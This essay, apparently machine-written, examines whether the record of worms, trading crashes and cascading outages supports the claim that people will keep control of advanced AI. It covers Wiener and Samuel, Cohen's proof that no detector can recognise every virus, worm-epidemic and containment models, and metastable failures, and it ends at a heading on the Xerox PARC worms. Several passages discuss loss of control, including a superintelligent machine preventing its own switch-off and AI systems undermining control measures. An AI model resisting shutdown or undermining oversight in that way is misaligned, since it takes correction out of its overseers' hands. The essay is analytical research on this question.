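# Worms, flash crashes and software outages as evidence about human control of computing

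## The claim that computing has stayed under human control, and how to test it

Since the late 1970s programmers have written software that copies itself between computers, and some of it has spread much further than they intended. Automated trading systems have moved prices faster than their supervisors could react, as in the "flash crash" that hit American share markets on 6 May 2010. Single software faults have stopped computers in many organisations on the same day. Engineers and regulators study such events mainly to prevent more of them, but the events are also relevant to the dispute over whether people can expect to stay in control of advanced artificial intelligence, meaning AI that would match or surpass human experts at most intellectual work.

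People who expect control to last often argue from history. In its strongest form, their argument is that people have kept directing every powerful technology they have built. Boilers burst, aircraft crashed and reactors melted down, but people still decided which ones to build, run and scrap. Computers are perhaps the best example. They calculate far faster than any person, they are used in banks, hospitals and power stations, and criminals attack them daily, yet after each failure somebody found the cause, repaired it and went back to using the machines. Advanced AI will be one more technology running on computers, so, the argument goes, people should assume they will direct it too until somebody gives a reason specific to AI for thinking otherwise.

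The claim that computing has stayed under human control is consistent with any number of accidents, provided that each one stayed limited and ended with people back in charge.

Versions of the claim that computing has stayed under human control are common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records four speakers who held that people can oversee AI systems, unplug them or shut them down. Three speakers argued that people can avoid the danger because it would come from a loss of control, and people can keep control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists "AI Is Just Software" and "Humans Will Remain in Control" among the objections it addresses. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves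 attention because the outcome would be so severe.

The argument combines a historical claim that people kept control of computing with an inference that computing is a good guide to advanced AI. Either can be wrong even if the other is right.

### Priors and reference classes

The words "until somebody gives a reason" make this a claim about priors. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing the evidence specific to the case. A reference class is the set of past cases the person considers similar enough to set the prior.

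Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready on time. A friend counts twenty kitchens that builders have fitted nearby and finds that fourteen ran late. These twenty are the reference class, and they give a prior probability of 14 in 20, or 70%, that the family's kitchen will run late. Then the family learns that its builder already has every part in the garage. If builders who finish on time are three times as likely to have the parts in advance as builders who run late, the odds of a late finish fall from 14 to 6 to 14 to 18, or a probability of about 44%. The family could also question the reference class. If the friend counted only new flats and the family lives in a crooked old house, 70% was a poor prior.

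The claim about AI also needs a reference class, and the prior depends heavily on which one is chosen. People have kept control of almost all the software ever run. But payroll programs and word processors do not copy themselves onto strangers' machines, so counting more of them provides no evidence about the programs that do. The record for self-copying programs alone looks considerably worse.

Some people would leave software out of the argument altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present AI, has pointed to the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025), in the essay *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, replies that people already control entities with superhuman capabilities, namely nation states and large corporations. Both comparisons address the capability of the thing being controlled, which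 worms and trading programs lack. But worms and trading programs are a better guide to how computer systems escape their operators' control, which neither comparison covers.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Both sides of the present dispute go back to an exchange in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a view he wanted to reject. Many people, he wrote, believe that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and conclude that it must "remain continually subject to man".

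One of Wiener's objections was, in effect, that older machines were the wrong reference class for newer ones. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had warned that machines might take control of mankind, and people had dismissed the warning. Butler's machines supplied only power. By 1960 machines also did some thinking and communicating, so Wiener held that assumptions that had seemed axiomatic a generation earlier no longer carried over. He made a similar point about chess. As the theory of the game develops, older games become less relevant, and a good player has to judge how much of the past still applies.

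Wiener's main argument was about speed. He granted that people can probably understand the behaviour of any machine they build, sooner or later. But the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, and by then criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who sees the danger and brakes only when the car is already running into a wall.

Wiener also thought that a working switch would not be enough, because a person needs to know when to use it. Some patients with nerve disease have healthy muscles but cannot stand up, because they can no longer sense the position of their limbs. Similarly, the owner of an automatic bottle factory set for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose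 is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener based most of this argument on analogy and fable, including the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie of the *Arabian Nights*. His one real case was checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. He took this to mean that the programs had escaped their makers' completely effective control.

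Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers better than he did, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to show, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

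Samuel gave his fullest explanation to a journalist, in a *Fortune* article titled *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He said the checkers program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. He also said machines would one day program other machines and even design better ones, but only after people had shown them how, which would require people to understand more than the machines did.

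Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different questions, Samuel about where a machine's purposes come from and Wiener about whether people can correct the machine in time. The sorcerer's apprentice's broom has no will of its own and does exactly what he told it, yet it floods the house. Wiener could therefore have accepted nearly all of Samuel's reply and kept his own conclusion. He could not have accepted the step from "it only does what we told it" to "we can always change what it does", which Samuel's reply does little to support.

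Samuel also acknowledged an exception that matters more now than it did then: people might build a machine as complex as the brain, whose connections strengthen with successful responses, and it might act independently of them. He put the chance at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's language models are not copies of a brain, but they are made by training artificial neural networks, a method much closer to Samuel's exception than to the hand-written rules he was defending. His rule that people must understand a task before a machine can do it fits these models poorly.

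By 1981 Samuel was using computing's history as evidence against Wiener's fears. In comments drafted that March on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". This is close to the modern form of the claim under test. How well the record supports the claim depends heavily on when it is assessed. Samuel wrote seven years before the Morris worm, the first self-copying program to disrupt much of the Internet.

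Both views have persisted. An article in the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing (1977) complained that people had been repeating the "stupid-computer myth", that a computer can only do as it is told, for more than a hundred years. In support of Wiener's view, *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, describes how the computer scientist Stuart Russell returned to Wiener's observations to question the assumptions of the whole field. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* generalizes Wiener's warning about purposes. It argues that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly, so a more capable machine that pursues the objectives it is given may do harm.

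### Worms, viruses and cascades

Newspapers have used "virus" for most runaway software. After the Morris worm of November 1988, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford distinguished worms from viruses in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). A worm is a program that runs by itself and "can propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines". A virus is code that "adds itself to other programs", including the operating system, and runs only when somebody runs the program that carries it. The term "worm" comes from the tapeworms in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

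Some of Spafford's colleagues wanted to call the 1988 program a virus because it was destructive, whereas earlier worms had done useful work for their makers. Spafford refused, arguing that a program should be named for the way it spreads, because people often lack the information to judge intent and effect and disagree about what the words mean. Calling a program a worm therefore doesn't indicate whether anyone lost control of it.

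The payload is the part of a malicious program that acts on the infected machine, for example by deleting files or stealing passwords, as opposed to the part that spreads the program. A patch is a software change that repairs a fault or closes a flaw that a worm uses. A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator controls. A cascade is a failure in which one component's fault causes faults in others, which cause more. An ordinary faulty update can start a cascade without any malice or self-copying code.

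### Four tests of control

Somebody who says that a system "stayed under control" may be answering any of four questions.

- Intent: did it do what its maker meant?
- Scope: did it stay where its maker meant it to stay?
- Stopping: could anyone halt it?
- Recovery: did anyone undo the damage?

A machine can follow its code without doing what its maker intended. If a programmer types one wrong digit, the machine will use that digit exactly as written. Samuel's rule is true of that machine, but the machine still fails the test. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), an essay on what "control" means for machines, describes a permanent gap between what people can specify about a program in advance and what the program does when it runs.

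A system can pass one test of human control and fail another. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, did much of what its makers wanted but also spread to computers far from its target. Administrators stopped the Morris worm, but only after it had reached thousands of machines. The machinery in Wiener's bottle factory stayed on site, and the owner could have switched it off at any time, but he still went bankrupt.

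The stopping test draws the most confident answers. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* describes "We can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common reply to worries about superintelligent AI, and adds that Alan Turing raised the idea himself without putting much faith in it. The article objects that a superintelligent machine would foresee the switch and prevent its use. Worms can't foresee anything, but they are hard to stop for a simpler reason. Any owner can unplug one computer, but a worm may have copies on machines that belong to thousands of owners, and a single copy left running can start the spread again.

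The optimistic argument relies most on recovery, since it doesn't count an accident against human control once people have repaired the damage. Wiener saw a limit to such evidence. He wrote that nobody could train a machine to fight a nuclear war on real experience, because gathering enough of it would probably mean that humanity had already perished. Many repaired failures are good evidence about failures of that kind and size, but much weaker evidence about larger ones.

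### Whose control

Each of the four questions also has to specify whose control it is about. When a criminal uses a botnet to send spam, the machines carry out his commands as he intended, and he can stop the program when he likes. The people who own the machines never agreed to run it, and most do not know it is there. The police, acting for everybody else, would like it gone but may have no way to remove it. The botnet is under human control because the criminal controls it, even though its victims and society do not.

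In 1964 Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that a computer in irresponsible hands may be a dangerous weapon, "just like a knife". The comparison fits the spam botnet, but not a worm that its author cannot call back after releasing it, because nobody controls the worm any longer. The *International AI Safety Report* applies the same standard to AI, defining loss of control as AI systems operating outside *anyone's* control, with no clear path to regaining it.

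By this standard, most computer crime is not evidence that machines have escaped human control, though knowing that a stranger is in charge is little comfort to the victim. The cases that matter most to the claim are those in which the author, owners and authorities all failed to stop a program, and these are a small part of the record.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that people may passively cede control, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to preserve it. Wiener worried about the first possibility. Interviewed for the same magazine feature as Fano, he said that people could keep machines under control if they used them to extend their own powers, but not if they left everything to the machines.

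### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on the historical half of the claim. One is theory, which researchers can use to prove that no program will ever perform a certain task perfectly, such as detecting every virus, and to work out the conditions under which an infection dies out. These results hold only for systems that match the theory's assumptions, and they don't show how often trouble occurs in practice.

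Laboratory experiments show that something is possible and, because researchers can repeat the run with one thing changed, often why it happens. They provide less evidence about how far it would spread outside the lab and whether people could stop it, since the researchers set the experiment's limits and can shut it down.

A case report follows one incident in detail and shows who noticed what, when they noticed it, and which remedy worked, so it is the best source on how people regained control. But people write up the incidents that went badly, so case reports cannot show how often incidents go badly, and their accounts of the maker's intent are often guesses. Network measurements make up for some of these limits. Researchers who watch traffic across large parts of the Internet can estimate how many machines a worm reached, how fast it spread, and how many years it lingered, but they see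 addresses rather than owners and learn almost nothing about intent or damage.

Official inquiries can obtain evidence that outsiders cannot, such as a trading firm's order records or a supplier's internal tests. But they usually examine single events that were already costly or embarrassing, and the authority running an inquiry may be the one that was supposed to supervise the system when it failed.

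## Theory: whether spreading code and spreading faults can be predicted and contained

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, proved that no inspection procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will copy itself. This limit applies even if Samuel was right that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so that everything a program will do is already in its code.

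### Why no program can recognise every virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus much as Spafford later did, as a program that adds itself to other programs, but allowed each copy to differ from the original. Under this definition, a virus need not do damage. Cohen described one that would ask the user's permission and compress files to save disk space. He also pointed out that a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into code a machine can run, meets the definition whenever somebody uses it to compile a new version of itself.

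Cohen's argument starts by supposing that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly returns either "virus" or "not a virus". He then describes a program, C, that can run D and works as follows.

1. C runs D on C's own code.
2. If D returns "virus", C leaves all other programs alone.
3. If D returns "not a virus", C copies itself into another program.

If D returns "virus", C infects nothing, so C is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program, so C is a virus and D is wrong. Since the argument assumes nothing about how D works, it rules out every perfect detector. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof also covers worms if C sends a copy to another machine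 in step 3.

Watching programs run instead of reading their code does not avoid the problem. A virus opens and changes files, as many legitimate programs do, so the observer needs a rule for telling infections from legitimate changes. Cohen used the example of a compiler to show why no such rule can be perfect. Whether a compiler spreads a virus depends on the text it is given, so the observer has to judge whether that text contains a virus, and Cohen had just proved that this cannot be done perfectly from the text's appearance.

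The proof establishes only that every detector gets at least one program wrong, not how many it gets wrong, and the program in the proof, C, is unusual. An antivirus company could flag anything that contains a copy of its own scanner. The scanner would then be wrong about C, but C would do nothing and the customer would lose very little. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach, but there are far too many to check in practice.

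Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice. Cohen's theorem does not rule out a detector that sometimes raises false alarms or gives no answer. Cohen also noted that any particular virus can be detected. His sample virus wrote the line "1234567" at the top of each file it infected, to avoid infecting the file twice, and a short program that refused to run files with that line would have stopped it. But the virus writer could change the line to "123456", and the defender would then need a new program.

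Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep evolving against each other indefinitely. He also proved that no program can always tell whether two programs are versions of the same virus. The proof imagines two versions that each run the detector on the pair. If the detector reports that they are equivalent, one prints 0 and the other prints 1, so they differ. If it reports that they are not, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs this theorem with the later discovery of undetectable viruses. These can rewrite themselves into so many forms, some containing the detector itself, that no program can recognise them without error. Cohen's remark that any particular virus can be detected therefore holds for a virus with a fixed form, but not for every virus that keeps changing.

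The theorem removes one kind of assurance that people keep control of computing, because nobody can promise to examine all software in advance and let through only the programs that will never spread. It has much less bearing on whether people can stop a virus once it is running.

### Stopping a virus without recognising it

According to Cohen, a virus can spread only if people share information, can pass on what they receive, and have computers that can treat what arrives as a program. If A shares with B and B shares with C, a virus on A's machine can reach C even if A and C have never heard of each other. Removing any of the three conditions limits the infection, and the defender does not have to recognise the virus.

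Cutting off all sharing, a policy Cohen called isolationism, is certain to stop an infection from spreading. A milder version divides users into closed groups, so that an infection in one group cannot reach the next. Another version counts how many times a file has changed hands and makes it unusable after a set number. If that number is one, users have to trust only the people who send them files directly, not the people those senders trusted. A system can also restrict what incoming data may do. For example, a mail program that can only display text cannot infect anything, whatever the text contains.

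These measures make computers less useful, and Cohen thought the problem would get worse over time. Tracking exactly which information has influenced which file takes an impractical amount of computation, so a real system has to use cautious estimates. These block some harmless sharing, and as the blocks accumulate, the system drifts towards isolation. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

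So people could always have contained viruses by giving up most of the benefits of networks. They chose to stay connected and accept some infections. A failure of the scope test in a connected network results partly from that choice.

Cohen also pointed out that if a computer keeps running while a virus is being removed, programs that are still infected can reinfect those already cleaned. Unless the operators interrupt the service, or isolate users in groups and clean each group in turn, they have to remove the virus faster than it spreads.

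### The growth of an epidemic

Doctors had worked out the mathematics of epidemics long before there were computers to infect. In the simplest version, every infected machine picks its targets at random and never recovers. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and let *K* be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start. The share then grows according to

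da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

The factor *a* is there because more infected machines means more attackers. The factor (1 − *a*) is there because, as the infection spreads, more of the attacks land on machines that already have it. If the outbreak starts with one machine out of *N*, the solution is

a(t) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−Kt))

An example with 360,000 vulnerable machines, one initial infection and K = 1.8 an hour roughly matches Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001.

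| Hours since first infection | Machines infected | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 220 | 0.06% |
| 5 | about 7,900 | 2% |
| 6 | about 43,000 | 12% |
| 7.1 | 180,000 | 50% |
| 9 | about 348,000 | 97% |

At first, the number of infected machines doubles every 23 minutes. The worm takes about four and a half hours to reach 1% of its targets and only another five to reach 99%. A defender who notices it at 1% has about two and a half hours before half the machines are infected.

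Published values of *K* for Code Red differ. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the equation to hourly counts of the worm's attempts on one organisation's network and got 1.8 for the outbreak of 19 July. They got about 0.7 for the worm's return on 1 August, a value Staniford had posted to a security mailing list that day in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001). The worm's code had not changed, so they inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40% of its July level. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated a worm like Code Red in which each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among the Internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, that gives a *K* of about 3.0 infections an hour. The table uses 1.8 because it was fitted to recorded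 traffic, whereas ten attempts a second was a simulation setting.

The equation assumes that every machine is equally fast, that the number of vulnerable machines is fixed, and that nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. It also assumes that the worm chooses its targets well. An earlier version of Code Red had a faulty random number generator, so every copy tried the same list of addresses, and it never infected many machines. Despite these simplifications, Staniford and colleagues found that the curve followed the July outbreak reasonably well. This is probably in part because few administrators could react within a working day, which made the assumption about repairs nearly true.

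Predictions for a single outbreak are less precise, because the first few infections depend on luck. When Moore and colleagues simulated their worm 100 times, it infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, and at most 80% in 95 of the simulations. They argued that a defence designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail.

### The containment threshold

In this model a worm with any positive value of *K* eventually infects every vulnerable machine, and a lower *K* only delays it. Real infections can die out because people clean or disconnect infected machines. Epidemiologists therefore use R, the average number of other machines that each infected machine would infect early in the outbreak before someone cleans or disconnects it. The outbreak grows if R is above one and dies out if R is below one.

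Suppose defenders block a share *b* of all contacts between infected and vulnerable machines. Each infected machine then infects R × (1 − b) others. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below one, so *b* has to be greater than 1 − 1/R. Defenders have to block more than half of these contacts if R is 2, and more than 90% if R is 10.

R is very large for a fast worm. At 1.8 infections an hour, a machine that stays infected for a full day would infect about 43 others, so defenders would have to block almost 98% of contacts to stop the worm. If an automatic system disconnected each machine after 20 minutes, the same machine would infect only 0.6 others on average, and the worm would die out without any other defence. This fits Wiener's argument about speed, since whether people can stop a worm depends on how fast it spreads relative to how fast they respond. His driver who brakes too late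 corresponds to an R above one.

Moore and colleagues compared two methods to test how fast and how complete a defence would need to be. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines known to carry the worm, so defenders have to list each newly infected machine. Content filtering drops any traffic that matches the worm's code, so one description is enough to block every copy. In the most favourable case, every machine on the Internet took part and received each warning at the same moment. They counted a defence as fully effective if it held the infection to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of outbreaks.

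Against a worm with Code Red's settings, blacklisting was fully effective only if the system reacted in less than 20 minutes, while content filtering worked with reaction times of up to two hours. The 20-minute limit agrees with the threshold. At three infections an hour, a machine takes 20 minutes on average to infect another, so cutting it off sooner keeps R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects, below one.

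Faster worms leave defenders much less time. At 100 attempts a second, ten times the rate assumed for Code Red, defenders had to start blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 to hold the infection to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. Moore and colleagues judged from the Code Red outbreak that human administrators cannot routinely intervene in less than 24 hours, so only an automatic system could meet any of these limits. Staniford and colleagues calculated that a worm whose author had prepared a complete list of targets could infect nearly all of them in tens of seconds, too fast for any human response.

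Universal participation was unrealistic, so Moore and colleagues also tested partial coverage on a map of the Internet from the day of the July outbreak. With a two-hour reaction time and filters at the borders of 75% of customer networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the largest Internet providers worked far better because most traffic passes through them. Filters at the top 20 providers kept the infection to a minority of machines, and filters at the top 40 kept it below 5%.

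Filters at the 100 largest providers could not hold the infection below 18% against the worm that made 100 attempts a second, even if they reacted instantly. At that speed, one infected machine would find about 30 vulnerable ones an hour, or roughly 720 in the simulated day. The threshold formula then requires defenders to block about 99.86% of contacts, but the filters covered only 99.7% of the paths between networks.

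These results come from simulations of simplified worms on the Internet of 2001, and they assume that filters can recognise the worm. Moore and colleagues noted that if a worm rewrote itself on every machine, each copy might need its own description, and filtering would then work no better than blacklisting. Defenders would have 20 minutes instead of two hours. Cohen's theorem about evolving viruses therefore matters in practice even where people don't need a perfect detector, because it affects how much time they have.

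### Networks with a few very connected machines

A worm that tries random addresses can reach any vulnerable machine directly. A virus that travels by e-mail or shared files can spread only through people's contacts, and some people have far more contacts than others. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani (2001) modelled this kind of spread in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*. In their model, infected machines recover after a while but can catch the virus again. The virus persists if its rate of spread along each link, divided by the rate of recovery, exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the average number of links per machine divided by the average of the *squared* number of links.

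Because the number of links is squared, a few highly connected machines, or hubs, have a large effect on the threshold. If 1,000 machines have about 8 links each, the threshold is roughly 1/8, or 0.125. If 990 of them instead have 4 links and the other 10 have 400, the average is still about 8, but the average square rises from 64 to about 1,600, and the threshold falls to about 0.005. A virus about 25 times less infectious can then survive. In a scale-free network, where a few machines have an enormous number of links, the average square keeps growing as the network grows. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that the threshold is close to zero in a very large network of this kind, so even a weakly infectious virus can persist.

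In records of virus sightings, computer viruses typically survived for about six to fourteen months while infecting only a tiny share of computers. Older models predicted that viruses this weak would die out quickly, because they were below the threshold of infectiousness needed to keep spreading. "Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks" proposes a model in which this threshold disappears on an infinitely large network, so a weakly infectious virus persists at a very low level, which matches the records. Real networks are finite, so their threshold is small but not zero. The model also doesn't apply well to worms like Code Red, which don't spread through people's contacts.

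By the same arithmetic, protecting the 10 hubs in the example leaves no remaining machine with more than 4 links and raises the threshold to at least 0.25, higher than it was in the even network. Similarly, Moore and colleagues found that filtering traffic at 100 well-connected providers worked better than filtering it at more than 5,000 randomly chosen networks. People who know where the hubs are and have the hub owners' cooperation can therefore contain an infection with far less effort than full coverage would take.

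Moore and colleagues doubted that anyone could organise automatic repairs across hundreds of thousands of organisations, because the necessary trust and coordination did not yet exist. Since then, large software companies have made automatic updates normal. The company that sends out the updates is now a hub itself, and a faulty update can break millions of machines within hours, as quickly as a good one can close a flaw on them.

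### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, developed the best-known theory of how faults spread through complicated systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he drew on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Pumps that fed water to the cooling system stopped. A relief valve opened, as designed, and then stuck open. A lamp in the control room appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The reactor was losing water through the valve, but the operators thought it had too much and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted. The original faults were unremarkable, and the operators' decisions made sense given what their instruments showed.

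Perrow argued that such accidents come from two properties of a system, complex interaction and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see directly, for example because the parts share a pipe or a power supply. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault at one station usually affects the next, where everybody can see it. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and no chance to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can wait a few days. Perrow rated nuclear power stations high on both properties.

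When a system has both complex interactions and tight coupling, operators cannot understand a failure as it unfolds and cannot gain time to work it out. Perrow concluded that such systems will have accidents that no improvement in design or training can rule out. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices might not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest, and at Three Mile Island one of the failed parts was itself a safety valve. Perrow also thought that no organisation could be managed well for both properties, because complex interactions call for letting the people on the spot improvise, while tight coupling calls for drilled obedience to a central plan. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and keeping and improving systems such as airlines and chemical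 plants.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, doubted that organisations were this helpless. They studied organisations that ran hazardous, complicated systems with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, a young and constantly changing crew lands aircraft on a short moving deck, often at night. The researchers found that crews trained continually, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes. They also found that orders came down through the ranks in quiet periods, but when the deck was busy, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. Perrow had argued that an organisation could not be both centralised and decentralised, but the Berkeley group thought it had found several that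 switched between the two.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons, which looked excellent from outside. He found a series of near misses that supported Perrow, including one caused by an alarm network meant to make the weapons safer. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring error caused the alarm to send pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before take-off.

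Neither theory is easy to test. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough for others to measure them, that few real accidents fit his description, and that most disasters follow from warnings that managers ignored. Long periods without accidents also don't disprove Perrow's theory, because it predicts only that one will happen eventually. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so it could describe what they did but could not show that others would get the same results by copying them. Sagan's cases also show that a good public record can hide many near misses.

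The evidence supports both the Berkeley group's claim that people can run dangerous systems safely for decades and Perrow's claim that this doesn't make the systems safe in themselves. The aircraft carriers' safety record depends on constant training, generous budgets and crews who can see at once when something goes wrong. Such a record is therefore evidence of lasting human control only if the next organisation works as hard to maintain it.

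### Failures that outlast their cause

Perrow's terms are hard to measure, but engineers who run large online services have described one kind of system accident with simple arithmetic. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named it metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A brief disturbance, the trigger, pushes a service into a degraded state, and a feedback loop, the sustaining effect, keeps it there after the trigger has gone.

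Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. The programs that send the requests wait a few seconds for an answer and, if none comes, resend the request once. Then a network fault halves the service's capacity for a minute. Requests arrive faster than the servers can process them, and a queue grows until every request waits in it longer than its sender's time limit. The servers keep working through the queue, but their answers arrive too late to be used, so nearly every request fails. Because each request is now sent twice, the servers receive 1,600 requests a second, 800 new ones and 800 repeats.

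An engineer then repairs the network, and capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second. But 1,600 a second are still arriving, so the queue does not shrink, and requests keep failing and producing the extra 800. The overload lasts until new requests fall below 500 a second, when new requests and repeats together total less than 1,000. To end it, the operators have to turn away more than three in eight customers, although the service was handling all of them a few minutes earlier. Once the queue has cleared and requests succeed again, the repeats stop and the operators can let everyone back in.

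The overload in this example persists because the servers waste their work. If they instead rejected the excess immediately and answered the other 1,000 requests in time, 600 of the 1,600 arriving requests, or three in eight, would fail. Only 300 of the 800 new requests would then need repeating, so about 1,100 would arrive in the next round and about 870 in the one after, and the overload would end by itself. Engineers call this deliberate rejection load shedding. With slow failures and late answers, however, the same service can stay in either of two states at 800 requests a second, healthy or broken.

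*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) generalised the calculation. The highest safe load is the service's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the work. One repeat per request gives a factor of 2, hence the limit of 500. Two repeats give a factor of 3 and a limit of about 333. If senders repeat their requests without limit, no load is safe. Feedback can also reduce capacity. When a long queue fills a server's memory, for instance, the server spends more time clearing memory and less on requests, so the queue grows.

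Below the limit, a service recovers by itself once the trigger is gone. Huang and colleagues call a service above the limit vulnerable. It may run for years without trouble, and whether a given trigger breaks it depends partly on how quickly people respond. In the example, if engineers repair the network while repeats still add fewer than 200 requests a second, total arrivals stay under 1,000 a second and the service recovers. A few minutes later, the same repair does not restore the service.

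Operators knowingly run their services in this risky zone because avoiding it is expensive. The service in the example would have to leave half its capacity idle. Huang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a database can answer 300 requests a second and a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The database's answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the failure sustains itself. Perrow's tight coupling results here from a decision to save money, since spare capacity is the slack that would give people time to react.

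Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common such failures are, and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. Engineers' mistakes, including faulty updates and hidden bugs, set off about 45% of the 22 cases, and sudden surges in load about 35%. Repeated requests sustained more than half. The outages whose length was reported lasted from about an hour and a half to more than three days. Companies publish reports mainly on serious failures, the reports vary in detail, and the researchers sometimes had to use their judgement. The study can therefore show that metastable failures occur widely and last a long time, but not what share of all failures they make up.

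Isaacs and colleagues (2025), engineers at a large cloud company, wrote in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public cloud services, and that metastable failures are a rare exception. The claim is plausible, though they were describing their own industry. Brooker (2021), commenting on the paper by Bronson and colleagues, thought that its list of triggers, which includes repeated requests, caching and slow handling of errors, covered only a small part of the possible causes. If he is right, engineers who guard against every trigger on the list will still miss many others.

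A metastable failure is easier to stop than a worm because one company usually owns the servers and can shed load, add capacity or restart the machines. In more than half of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, engineers recovered by shedding load. But they often began by fixing the trigger, since it looked like the cause, and then found that the service stayed down. Engineers who did not understand the feedback loop also could not tell how much load to remove, which made outages longer.

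Prediction remains the harder problem. In *Modeling Metastability* (2025), Haeberlen sketched a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. Bronson and colleagues had earlier surveyed the techniques engineers use against known metastable failures. They concluded that engineers had devised most of these techniques after an outage, and that nobody yet had a systematic way to build services that withstand unknown metastable failures. To calculate a service's safe load, its operators need to know every loop that could multiply its work, including those nobody designed.

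## Experiments: self-copying programs in the laboratory, from 1979 to 2026

Engineers can miss a feedback loop even in a small program that they wrote themselves. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how this happened at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Shoch and Hupp had built their worms to do useful work on a private network, with the cooperation of the computers' users, but one worm still crashed about 100 machines overnight.

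### The worms at Xerox PARC

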